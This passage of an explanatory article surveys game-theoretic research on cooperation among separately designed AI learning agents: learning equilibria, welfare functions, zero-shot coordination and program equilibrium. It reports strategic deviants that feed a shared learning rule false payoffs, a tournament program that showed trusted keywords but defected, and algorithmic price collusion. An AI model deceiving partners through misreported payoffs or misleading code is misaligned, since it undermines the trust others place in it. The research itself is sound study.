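# Shared randomness, commitment and verification of learning algorithms in decentralised cooperation

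## Games, learning agents and what infrastructure means here

Two firms face a problem of decentralised cooperation when each puts a learning software agent to work in the same market and no authority governs both. Each agent acts for its own firm and keeps changing its behaviour after deployment, partly in response to the other agent. Both firms might gain if their agents shared a warehouse or took turns on a congested network, but neither firm can give orders to the other's agent, and each may not know how the other's agent learns. Work in game theory, cryptography and machine learning points to three things the firms could share to make cooperation more secure: a random device that both trust, a way for each to commit to a learning algorithm, and a way to check what the other is running.

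An agent's principal is the person or organisation for whom it acts and who chooses its design. The assumption that agents keep learning does not always hold. In the experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), the pricing algorithm had finished learning before any participant encountered it. The experimenters chose this design because firms often deploy reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from numerical rewards) in that way. Still, according to *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025), learning algorithms increasingly work among other learners, and an agent with fixed behaviour fits the same framework as a learner whose updates are always zero.

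### One dilemma, played once and played repeatedly

A game is any interaction in which each player's result also depends on what the others do. A payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for one player. The best-known example of a game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners and their sentences. The version here comes from Clifton and Riché's *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*. Firm A's payoff is listed first in each cell.

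| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **A defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B cooperates, A gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets −2 by defecting and −3 by cooperating. Defecting is one point better for A either way, and the same holds for B. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium (a combination of moves from which no player gains by changing only its own move). Both firms get −2, although each would get −1 if both cooperated.

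A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. If B cooperates with probability q, A's best reply is still to defect, which gives A an average payoff of −2(1 − q). B minimises this by setting q to zero, so A's minimax payoff is −2, the same as its payoff in the Nash equilibrium.

Repeating the game can make cooperation sustainable. Suppose the firms meet every week with no known last week, and each values a payoff next week at δ times the same payoff today, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. Both agents cooperate until one defects, and then both defect forever. Continued cooperation gives each agent −1 per week. An agent that defects gets 0 once and −2 in every later week, a discounted average of −2δ. Defecting is no better than cooperating when −2δ ≤ −1, so the agents can sustain cooperation if δ is at least one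 half.

Economists call the general result the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that in a two-player game, any feasible payoff combination (any weighted average of the cells in the table) that gives each player more than their minimax payoff can arise in equilibrium if the players are patient enough. In the equilibria they construct, carrying out a punishment is also in the punisher's own interest. With three or more players, they needed an extra condition so that the group could reward those who had given up payoff to punish. The Prisoner's Dilemma is an easy case because its Nash equilibrium already holds everyone to the minimax payoff, as Manea (2016) points out in *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*. A return to mutual defection is therefore both a credible threat and the harshest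 one available. If the players know which round is the last, however, they never cooperate. Both defect in the last round because nothing follows it, hence also in the round before, and so on back to the start.

The theorem allows many equilibria in the repeated game, including mutual cooperation, perpetual defection, and an arrangement in which both cooperate three quarters of the time and B alone defects in the remaining quarter. This arrangement gives A −1.5 and B −0.75, and A accepts it because the alternative is −2. The firms could use a calendar to schedule the rounds in which B defects, or choose them by a random draw that both can see. Fudenberg and Maskin assumed such a draw for convenience in 1986, but showed in *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games* (1991) that sufficiently patient players can do without it.

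### Policies, learning algorithms and the game between principals

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's previous move, is a policy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma; here the "situation" is simply what the partner did last. A learning algorithm sits one level higher, as a rule that turns an agent's history of observations into its current policy. Clifton and Riché, in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, write it as a function

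σᵢ : H → Θᵢ

where H is the set of possible histories and Θᵢ the set of parameter values, such as the weights of a neural network, that can define player i's policy. A history lists every past state of the environment together with both agents' actions and rewards, so the definition assumes that each agent sees what the other did and what it earned.

These two levels give two games. In the base game the deployed agents act and receive rewards. In the learning game the principals are the players, and each makes a single move, the choice of a learning algorithm, without seeing the other's choice. If the principals submit σ₁ and σ₂, then principal i's payoff is the long-run average reward of its agent:

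Vᵢ(σ₁, σ₂) = lim inf (as T → ∞) of (1/T) · E[Rᵢ⁰ + Rᵢ¹ + … + Rᵢᵀ]

Here Rᵢᵗ is the reward at time t, E denotes the expected value, and the "lim inf" is a cautious form of limit that still gives an answer when the average never settles. A learning equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the learning game. The pair (σ₁, σ₂) qualifies if

V₁(σ₁′, σ₂) ≤ V₁(σ₁, σ₂) for every σ₁′ in Σ₁, and V₂(σ₁, σ₂′) ≤ V₂(σ₁, σ₂) for every σ₂′ in Σ₂

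where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the sets of algorithms from which the principals may choose. In words, no principal gains by deploying a different algorithm while the other keeps its own.

Because the definition averages payoffs over an endless future, a finite stretch of losses does not affect the result, however long it lasts. Mistakes made while learning therefore do not count. They do matter to a firm with a budget, and some of the later experimental work limits the number of rounds and counts every one.

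The idea predates deep learning. In *Efficient Learning Equilibrium*, Brafman and Tennenholtz objected that game theorists required only the end point of learning to be in equilibrium, not the algorithms that led there. They asked for algorithms that are best replies to one another in every game of a given class, even though the agents do not know at the start which game they face. In their construction for two players with k actions each, the agents first try all k² combinations together, then compute a Nash equilibrium of the resulting game and play it. If there are several equilibria, they choose one using an ordering agreed beforehand. If one agent refuses to explore, the other punishes it by holding it down to its minimax payoff.

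### Why the two equilibria come apart

If the base game is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with long-run average payoffs, two tit-for-tat policies form a Nash equilibrium. They always cooperate and earn −1 each. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that always defected would average −2, and one that alternated between defecting and cooperating would average −1.5.

Now suppose each firm submits a learning algorithm that begins with tit-for-tat but switches permanently to unconditional cooperation once its partner has defected a hundred times in a row, on the theory that retaliation has failed. Two copies of this algorithm never reach the switch, so they play tit-for-tat for ever, and an observer of the base game would find a pair of policies in perfect equilibrium. Yet firm A can do better by submitting an algorithm that always defects. It collects 0 in the first round, −2 in each of the next ninety-nine,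 and 0 in every round after that. Its long-run average is 0 instead of −1, and firm B's is −3. The original learning algorithms were therefore not in equilibrium, even though the policies they played were. The weakness is in how B's agent learns from events that never occur when both firms submit the original algorithm, so a principal who watches two agents cooperate learns rather little about whether the arrangement is safe.

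A learning equilibrium doesn't guarantee a good result either. Suppose both agents compare what each action would have earned against the partner's past moves and gradually shift towards the better one. Defection always earns one point more, so both end up defecting and getting −2. Neither firm gains by replacing its algorithm, because the partner's agent will learn to defect against anything. Under Brafman and Tennenholtz's construction, the agents in this game explore jointly for four rounds and then also settle on mutual defection, the only Nash equilibrium of the single round. Brafman and Tennenholtz also describe a variant that aims for the greatest total payoff instead.

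In many other games, simple learners are not even stable. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, studied algorithms with "no swap regret", meaning that in the long run the agent could not have gained noticeably by replacing every use of one action with another. When all players use such algorithms, their average play approaches a recognised form of equilibrium. They proved that in almost any game where every Nash equilibrium requires some player to randomise, at least one side would still do significantly better by dropping its algorithm and committing to a well-chosen fixed strategy, to which the other side would then adapt. The result does not apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma because its equilibrium involves no randomising.

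Simulated price competition shows the same gap with messier algorithms. Cooperation here means sellers colluding against their customers, because "cooperative" refers only to the players' joint gain. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) models two designers who each choose among 1,000 settings for a Q-learner, a reinforcement learner that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. It simulates each of the million pairings forty times, over 40,000 rounds of pricing. Earlier studies had found that such learners can settle on high prices. But in the game between designers, the only equilibrium produced noisy prices slightly above the competitive level, and the paper concludes that strong collusion requires the designers to set their algorithms jointly.

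*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) reached a less reassuring conclusion for regulators. In its model, players choose a type of pretrained policy and a rule for updating it. When the sellers had equal costs, each of the three families of algorithms tested, including one built on language models, had at least one equilibrium with collusive prices. Unequal costs substantially suppressed collusion. The two studies are compatible because a learning equilibrium is relative to the menu of algorithms (Σ₁ and Σ₂ in the definition), and agents that already tend to cooperate make a different menu from agents that start from scratch. Any claim about whether cooperation is stable among learning agents must therefore specify the menu.

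### Choosing among equilibria

Since the Prisoner's Dilemma has learning equilibria at −1 each and at −2 each, principals who choose separately may land on the worse one. Clifton and Riché conclude that principals need to coordinate when they design their agents, and they propose to do it through a welfare function, a formula that scores outcomes by combining the parties' payoffs. The utilitarian version adds them up:

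w(σ₁, σ₂) = V₁(σ₁, σ₂) + V₂(σ₁, σ₂)

The egalitarian version takes the lower of the two payoffs. The Nash version multiplies the parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement. If each would get −2, mutual cooperation scores (−1 + 2) × (−1 + 2) = 1, while the lopsided arrangement described earlier scores 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.625.

All three formulas rank mutual cooperation first in this game, but they can disagree in others. If one outcome pays 6 and 1, another pays 3 each, and the fallback is zero, the sum favours the unequal outcome and the other two formulas favour the equal one. Clifton and Riché leave the choice of formula to the principals as an ethical judgement. Their target is a welfare-optimal learning equilibrium, a pair of learning algorithms that maximises the chosen welfare function and from which neither principal wants to depart. They built a family of algorithms based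 on this idea, called learning tit-for-tat, which punishes a partner that appears to be learning something else.

### Infrastructure outside the agents

One response to the dilemma is to change the agents' objectives. Suppose firm A trains its agent to maximise its own payoff plus α times B's. If the partner cooperates, cooperation is worth −1 − α to the agent and defection −3α. If the partner defects, the values are −3 and −2 − 2α. The agent therefore cooperates in both cases once α exceeds one half. But firm A's profits still follow the original table. If B leaves its agent selfish, B gets 0 and A gets −3, so the firms face the same dilemma again when they choose their agents' objectives.

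The alternative is to change the agents' surroundings and leave their goals alone. Suppose each firm pays a deposit of 1.5 to an escrow service, which keeps the money if that firm's agent defects. Defecting against a cooperator then yields −1.5 instead of 0, and defecting against a defector yields −3.5 instead of −2. Even a wholly selfish agent now does better by cooperating in both cases. Neither firm would want to be the only one bound, so the contract should take effect only when both have signed. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) calls such a device multilateral.

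*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols external to agents that shape how the agents interact with their surroundings. It contrasts these with interventions on the AI system itself, such as further training. In its comparison with road safety, driver training is an intervention on the driver, while traffic lights and roundabouts are infrastructure. The two approaches can support each other. Dafoe and colleagues make a related distinction between research on cooperation, which takes the agents' fundamental preferences as given, and alignment research, which aims to make an agent want what its principal intends.

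Infrastructure also differs in who controls it. In Dafoe and colleagues' account, centralised institutions involve an authority that can shape the rules and constrain participants, as a regulator could by fining either firm. In decentralised institutions, no single trusted authority makes and enforces decisions for the group, and participants regulate one another's behaviour, for instance through norms and informal sanctions. Real arrangements mix the two. *Cooperative Infrastructure*, a teaching curriculum from the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the example of identity documents for agents, which a government might issue centrally while the agents themselves decide to shun anyone without valid ones. According to the curriculum, decentralised designs deserve attention because a body with enough control over everyone's environment may not exist, or may have no interest in promoting cooperation.

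The escrow contract works only if somebody can tell whether an agent has defected. This is easy when defection is a visible move in a two-by-two game, but much harder when a firm defects by running a different learning algorithm from the one it announced. The three components address the harder case. A shared random device gives all agents the same unpredictable value, so they can take turns or settle on one of several equilibria without any of them controlling the choice. A commitment device binds a principal to its learning algorithm in a way others can rely on, using a penalty, hardware or, as in program equilibrium, programs that read one another before they act. Verification lets a principal check that a partner's agent runs the algorithm the partner committed to, either by inspecting the agent or by drawing inferences from its actions.

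## Why separately designed learners seem to need something in common

The argument that separately built agents need a shared random device, commitments and verification rests on premises about learning games that are true only in some settings. One is that these games have many equilibria, and principals who choose their algorithms separately may choose algorithms that belong to different ones. Another is that some learning rules lead a group to the efficient outcome, meaning the one with the greatest total payoff, but only when everyone runs them.

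### Algorithms from different equilibria

Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, explains why principals who agree to aim for a welfare-optimal learning equilibrium still haven't settled which agents to build. Many combinations of agents can qualify, and an agent from one combination may do arbitrarily badly against an agent from another. In Clifton's example, two AI teams separately train populations of agents until each population behaves fairly and stably. Agents from the two teams may still clash when they meet, because each population has settled into its own equilibrium.

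Which equilibrium a group reaches can depend on details of the learning rule. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, model agents that hold beliefs about one another's policies and test them against what they observe. An agent also explores by occasionally replacing a belief that has passed the test, and it does so less often when its payoff is higher. The player with the lowest payoff is therefore the most likely to disrupt an arrangement. With suitable settings, the group spends nearly all its time close to an equilibrium that makes the lowest payoff as high as possible. If one player's agent explores more than the others at the same payoff, the selection can shift towards equilibria where that player's payoff is higher, so a principal's choice of exploration rule may also determine who gains.

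Principals can disagree about who should gain. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an uneven version of Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers.

| | 2 chooses Bach | 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **1 chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **1 chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

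Bach maximises utilitarian welfare, with a total payoff of 5 against 4 for Stravinsky. Stravinsky maximises egalitarian welfare, because the worse-off player gets 2 instead of 1. Nash welfare, with a fallback of zero, is highest when the players choose between the concerts using a fair coin that both can see. Their average payoffs are then 3 and 1.5, which give a product of 4.5, while either concert alone gives 4.

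*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, shows that learners with different welfare functions can fail to coordinate in this game. Each agent learned a cooperative policy that maximised its welfare function, plus a punishment policy for when its partner stopped cooperating. Two agents from the same utilitarian training run averaged 3.97 and 1.01 per round, and two from the same inequality-averse run averaged 2.00 each. When a utilitarian agent met an inequality-averse one, both averaged 0.00, so in effect they never attended the same concert.

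Agents can also mismatch when nobody has chosen a welfare function. The same draft tested LOLA, a method in which each learner accounts for how its update will change its partner's next update. Pairs of policies from the same training run averaged 2.69 and 1.34, while pairs from different runs averaged about half as much (1.30 and 0.70), even though the algorithm and the game were the same.

Not every game has this difficulty. Stastny and colleagues point out that if one concert paid the first player 3 and the second player 2, and the other concert paid the reverse, every welfare function that treats the players alike would recommend tossing a fair coin. Welfare functions disagree in games where the players' positions differ, as they presumably do in most dealings between real firms.

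Agents may also start from different priors, the beliefs they hold before seeing any evidence. Clifton considers an agent that demands resources under threat, and a target that doesn't know whether the threatener has committed to carrying out the threat. Suppose the target would lose 4 by giving in, 10 if it refuses and the threat is carried out, and nothing if it refuses and the threat is a bluff. It then gives in only if it puts the chance of a real commitment above 40%. The threatener believes that the target puts this chance at 60%, so it commits and makes the threat. The target actually puts the chance at 20% and refuses. The threatener then carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both.

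A common prior would prevent this. If both agents started from 20%, a threatener able to commit itself would expect a refusal and make no threat. If both started from 60%, the target would pay, so the harm would be avoided only because the extortion succeeded. A common prior therefore doesn't guarantee fairness. The agents can't simply average the beliefs they report, because the target has a reason to understate its own. Clifton suggests that the principals agree beforehand on a measure of how well a belief fits the evidence both agents have seen. In high-stakes encounters, the agents would then adopt whichever belief fits best.

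### Efficient learning with one deviant

Agents could avoid some of these choices if they all used a rule that finds the efficient outcome in whatever game they face. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, studied rules of this kind that need very little information. A learning algorithm is completely uncoupled if an agent's behaviour depends only on its own past actions and payoffs:

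pᵢ(t) = Fᵢ(aᵢ(1), uᵢ(1), …, aᵢ(t − 1), uᵢ(t − 1))

Here pᵢ(t) gives the probabilities with which player i chooses each action in round t, and aᵢ and uᵢ are its earlier actions and payoffs. The player does not see the others' actions or payoffs. In a wind farm, for example, each turbine slows the wind for those behind it, but its controller may have data only on that turbine's settings and output.

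Shah and Marden used a rule that Marden, Young and Pao published in 2014 as their test case. Each agent stores a baseline action, a baseline payoff and a "mood", either content or discontent. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, ε is a small positive number, b lies between 0 and 1, and c is at least the number of players.

- A content agent repeats its baseline action with probability 1 − ε^c and otherwise experiments with another. If its action and payoff both match the baseline, nothing changes.
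- A discontent agent chooses an action at random.
- After a random choice, or whenever a content agent's action or payoff differs from its baseline, the agent records the new action and payoff. It is then content with probability ε^(b(1 − u)), where u is the new payoff, and discontent otherwise.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Shah and Marden use, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.5 and mutual defection gives each 0.2, while a lone defector gets 0.8 and its partner 0. With b = 1 and ε = 0.01, an agent accepts a payoff of 0.8 with probability 0.40, 0.5 with probability 0.10, and 0 with probability 0.01. When two discontent agents happen to cooperate, they both accept the result 1% of the time, compared with 0.4% for one-sided defection and 0.06% for mutual defection. Agents leave any of these outcomes only after a rare experiment, which is about equally rare in each case, so they spend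 more of their time in outcomes that are easier to enter. In general, the chance that everyone accepts an outcome is ε raised to the power of the sum of b(1 − uᵢ) over all players, where uᵢ is player i's payoff. The outcome with the highest total payoff has the smallest exponent, and its share of the time approaches 1 as ε shrinks.

This result applies to interdependent games, in which any group of players can affect the payoff of at least one player outside it. This lets one discontent player unsettle the others. The result also requires every player to follow the rule. The long-run results when one player deviates in the Prisoner's Dilemma are as follows.

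| Deviant's behaviour | Long-run outcome | Deviant gets | Partner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (follows the rule) | Both cooperate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Confused": acts at random | All four combinations equally often | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| "Stubborn": always cooperates | Partner defects | 0 | 0.8 |
| "Stubborn": always defects | Both defect | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Strategic: uses a b over 5/3 times the partner's | Partner cooperates, deviant defects | 0.8 | 0 |

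Against a confused player, the partner's payoff keeps changing whatever the partner does, so the partner never stays content and also ends up acting at random. Against a stubborn player, only the partner is learning, so it finds its own best reply. An agent that reliably takes the cooperative action therefore gets nothing from a partner whose learning rule is supposed to maximise the total payoff.

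A stubborn player can also spoil the outcome for others who are following the rule. In Shah and Marden's three-player example, each player chooses X or Y. If player 3 always plays Y, the payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 are these:

| | 2 plays X | 2 plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| **1 plays X** | 0, 0.1, 0 | 0, 0.9, 0.1 |
| **1 plays Y** | 0.1, 0, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0 |

The efficient outcome is at the top right, with a total of 1. But player 1 gets 0 from X and 0.1 from Y whatever player 2 does, so it learns to play Y. The group ends at the bottom right, where players 1 and 2 share 0.2 instead of 0.9. Player 3's fixed choice has broken the interdependence, because player 2 can no longer affect player 1's payoff.

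A better algorithm of the same type could not fix this. Shah and Marden's Theorem 3 shows that no completely uncoupled algorithm leads the players only to efficient outcomes in every interdependent game when one player is confused or stubborn. For a stubborn player, this holds even if its fixed action belongs to an efficient outcome, and even if the aim is only to maximise the total for everyone else. The confused case is immediate, since a player who defects half the time rules out steady mutual cooperation. For the stubborn case, change the top-right cell to 0, 0, 0.1. Efficiency now requires player 1 to play Y instead of X. But player 1 still gets 0 from X and 0.1 from Y, so an algorithm that uses only player 1's payoffs cannot distinguish the two games.

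A strategic deviant, which follows its own interest, may need to change only one number. If player j uses bⱼ while the others use b, the joint chance of acceptance depends on the sum of each player's own b times (1 − u). By Proposition 4, the group then maximises the others' total payoff plus r times player j's, where r = bⱼ/b. A higher b makes a player harder to satisfy with a low payoff, and the group drifts towards outcomes that satisfy that player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation scores 0.5 + 0.5r, and the outcome in which only j defects scores 0.8r, which is larger when r > 5/3. Shah and Marden's example uses r = 2, which gives 1.5 for mutual cooperation and 1.6 for j's defection.

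Because b cannot exceed 1, a partner whose own b is at least 0.6 is safe from this trick, but not from a deviant that switches to a different algorithm. Shah and Marden describe one that never experiments while content but becomes discontent more readily the lower its payoff. In the long run, only arrangements that give the deviant its highest possible payoff last, because the others keep breaking down. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the deviant gets 0.8 even when the partner's b is 1.

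Theorem 6 extends the point to every completely uncoupled algorithm. If such an algorithm leads to efficient outcomes in all interdependent games when everyone follows it, then in at least one of those games a player can gain by switching to another completely uncoupled algorithm, so it is not a learning equilibrium there. In the proof, the deviant runs the common algorithm but feeds it false payoffs, replacing 0.2 with 0.01, 0.5 with 0.02 and 0.8 with 0.9. The others' agents behave as they would if these were the deviant's real payoffs, so the group maximises the distorted total. That total is 0.52 for mutual cooperation and 0.9 when only the deviant defects, so the group moves to the second outcome and the deviant's true payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

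The theorems apply only to algorithms that are meant to work in every interdependent game and are used by agents that see only their own payoffs. An agent that knew it was playing this Prisoner's Dilemma could infer its partner's move from its own payoff, since cooperating yields either 0.5 or 0, and it could retaliate as tit-for-tat does. In Clifton and Riché's learning tit-for-tat, agents have still more information because they see each other's actions and rewards. Shah and Marden conclude that robustness may need communication or coordination, which is a weaker claim than saying it needs binding commitments or verification.

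### Agreement that identical goals still require

Research on zero-shot coordination, in which separately trained agents must work together at their first meeting, suggests that learners can fail to cooperate even when their interests don't conflict. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) discusses a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. An agent that trains with a copy of itself settles on one of the nine, and if each player's agent does so at random, they match only one time in nine. An earlier method called other-play trains agents to choose in a way that would still work if someone relabelled the equivalent levers. Both players then pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one with a different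 reward.

In the usual version of the problem, the players share no labels for the levers but do agree on a learning algorithm. Treutlein and colleagues showed that other-play can fail even with this agreement. In a second game, two players choose between two levers twice, gaining 1 for a match and losing 1 for a mismatch, and each sees the other's first choice. If they happen to match in the first round, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Either plan is optimal under other-play and earns 0.5 on average when both players follow it. If one repeats and the other switches, they average −0.5.

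Treutlein and colleagues therefore added a tie-breaking function that ranks the optimal policies so that everyone picks the same one. They proved that this version is optimal and that it is an equilibrium for all players to use it. In their experiments, the function was a neural network initialised from a fixed random seed, which the players would have to share. A coin toss visible to both players could serve a similar purpose. They were unhappy with this solution because zero-shot coordination was supposed to work without arbitrary agreements. They proposed instead that principals share only high-level ideas for algorithms, never seeds, parameters or code, but conceded that the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

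### Conventions as a substitute

According to this argument, principals need a common rule for selecting an equilibrium, a way to break the ties it leaves, and assurance that the others will follow both. People often coordinate with less. In an example that Treutlein and colleagues take from the economist Thomas Schelling, two friends who lose each other in New York City may both think of the same obvious meeting place. Such a place is a focal point, an option that stands out for reasons unrelated to its payoff. Agents that have learned from human writing might find focal points too.

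Language models did badly in a simple coordination game described in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026). Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal with a light for free, or pay 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. "Light on" could mean either animal, so with no prior agreement the sensible choice is to remove the wall and take a certain 5. Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" to mean cat, while GPT-5.2 said it was natural for it to mean dog. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases, but in only about 5% when told that its partner was another instance of itself. It then turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw.

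Hayler and colleagues also wrote a short set of principles telling agents to avoid arbitrary conventions. With these principles in their prompts, the agents consistently removed the wall. In some other games, the principles made them too cautious to form a useful convention during play. Developers would have to agree on the text first, so this remedy still requires a small amount of shared infrastructure.

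Results from stronger models better support the case for conventions. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave models up to two hours to write a program to play a cooperative game with unknown partners. The models could test each program only against itself. In one layout of the cooking game Overcooked V2, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 with their own copies and 196 with programs from separate sessions. The corresponding scores for standard self-play training were 172 and 36. Programs by different models also worked together, and the pairing of GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 did best. Memory of the benchmark probably doesn't explain these results, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the benchmark's six layouts and the programs did well on two new ones.

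Explicit conventions still helped in Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other limited hints. Claude Fable 5.1's programs played with a bot that follows conventions common among human players. They averaged 14.87 points when the model had no written description of those conventions and 20.25 when it had one.

For agents with a common goal, the objection looks strong, and it may grow stronger as models improve, because weaker models did worse in Chirra and colleagues' tests. But the successful agents did have something in common. All had instructions for playing with unknown partners, and Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that shared knowledge from pretraining may have helped. Their games also involved no conflict of interest, unlike the uneven concert game, where the greatest total and the equal split both stand out and each player has a reason to treat the one that favours it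 as obvious.

Some separately designed learners can overcome conflict and cooperate without agreed infrastructure. *The Danger Of Arrogance* (Levi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the finding that learners which try to shape their opponents can fail disastrously against copies of themselves. In Chicken, for example, each player tries to make the other give way, and neither does. The paper's method, WelFuSe, tries different welfare functions over many episodes and increasingly uses those that have worked well. It kept its advantage over simple learners and improved outcomes for both players when both used it. But WelFuSe needs repeated episodes to search, so it would have little to learn from in a single high-stakes encounter.

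Flexibility can also be costly. In one protocol from Stastny and colleagues, each agent announces which welfare functions it will accept, and the agents draw one at random from those on both lists. If the lists don't overlap, each agent falls back on its own favourite. The payoffs in the concert game are then:

| | 2 accepts only the inequality-averse function | 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| **1 accepts only the utilitarian function** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
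| **1 accepts both** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both players are flexible, either can gain by becoming stubborn while the other stays flexible. Player 1's payoff would rise from 3 to 4, or player 2's from 1.5 to 2. If both become stubborn, they get nothing.

### Agreeing on what to share

The protocol requires the agents to agree on the odds of the random draw, but Stastny and colleagues note that they will have different preferences about those odds, which creates another bargaining problem. The agents would then have to agree on a rule for settling that problem too. More generally, if principals can agree on a random device, a form of commitment and a method of verification, they could perhaps have agreed on the outcome directly. If they can't agree on an outcome, it isn't clear why they would find it easier to agree on these.

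Some components favour neither player. Each player does equally well with either of two fair coins, so choosing between them is a pure coordination problem. In Stastny and colleagues' version of the protocol for such problems, an agent never loses by announcing that it will accept either option. But the players still have conflicting interests over the odds the coin gives to Bach and Stravinsky.

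Players may also find it easier to agree on a rule before they know their positions. Once the players in the concert game know theirs, player 1 wants the utilitarian rule and player 2 the egalitarian one. If they choose beforehand, when each is equally likely to end up in either position, the utilitarian rule gives each an average of 2.5 and the egalitarian rule 2, so both prefer the utilitarian rule if they care only about averages. One such agreement can also cover many later encounters, including games that nobody foresaw, and it doesn't have to specify the agents completely. Clifton suggests that principals who can't coordinate on whole learning algorithms might still agree on bargaining procedures for the encounters with the highest stakes.

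These replies work less well between parties that already know which role they will have. A firm that expects to be player 1 in nearly every encounter has no reason to accept the egalitarian rule, however early the discussion takes place. A trusted coin and a reliable check on the other firm's algorithm would help carry out a bargain, but the two firms would still have to agree on one.

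## Commitments that depend on the partner's program

Suppose the two firms in the Prisoner's Dilemma have agreed that both agents should cooperate. Each firm still earns one point more if its own agent defects, so the agreement won't hold by itself. Only some kinds of commitment can secure it. A commitment is unilateral if one party makes it alone, and multilateral if it takes effect only when several parties have joined, as with the escrow contract described earlier. An unconditional commitment fixes an action in advance, while a conditional one makes the action depend on what someone else does.

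If firm A commits unconditionally to cooperate, B's agent defects, so B gets 0 and A gets −3. If A commits unconditionally to defect, B defects as well. But if A commits its agent to cooperate if B cooperates and to defect otherwise, B gets −1 by cooperating and −2 by defecting, so it cooperates. A's conditional commitment is enough for both to cooperate, provided that B sees it before acting.

Conditional commitments become circular when both agents make them at once. If each agent's rule is to match the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the rules. If one agent must match and the other must do the opposite, no outcome satisfies both rules. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two retailers who each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, so that no pair of prices fits both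 advertisements.

Their solution is to make each commitment depend on the other side's commitment device instead of on the action the device produces. In one of their examples, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Every pairing of lawyers has a definite result, and both spouses hiring flexible lawyers is an equilibrium. Software agents can do something similar if each can read the other's source code. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs.

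### Comparing source code

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave the simplest construction. Each firm submits a program that cooperates if the two programs are identical and defects otherwise. If both firms submit this program, both cooperate and each gets −1. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most −2. Neither firm gains by changing its program, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though they play only once. This avoids the circularity because the program compares the two texts without predicting what its partner will do.

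The weakness is that the texts must match exactly. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview by Filan, the Carnegie Mellon University researcher Caspar Oesterheld pointed out that the arrangement breaks if one program has an extra space or is worded as "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate", which means the same thing. Two firms could agree on an exact text beforehand, but this is harder if they write complicated agents separately and at different times. A looser comparison can be exploited, as in an early programming tournament that Oesterheld recalled. Many entries searched their opponent's code for particular words, and the winner, as he remembered it, contained the words but defected anyway.

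### Proving that the partner will cooperate

A program can instead look for a mathematical proof about its partner's behaviour. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, analyse a program called DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"). It searches all proofs up to k characters long for one showing that the partner will cooperate with it, and defects unless it finds one, in which case it cooperates.

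When two copies meet, both cooperate if k is large enough, even though each seems to need a proof that the other has found a proof, and so on without end. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect. The programs cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If one can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, the theorem guarantees that the statement does have a proof. Leaving aside the limit on length, the argument for two DUPOCs is as follows.

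1. The code shows that if there is a proof of mutual cooperation, both programs will find it and cooperate. One can prove this "if" statement without knowing whether such a proof exists.
2. Logic allows sentences that refer to themselves. Let S be the sentence "If S has a proof, both programs cooperate."
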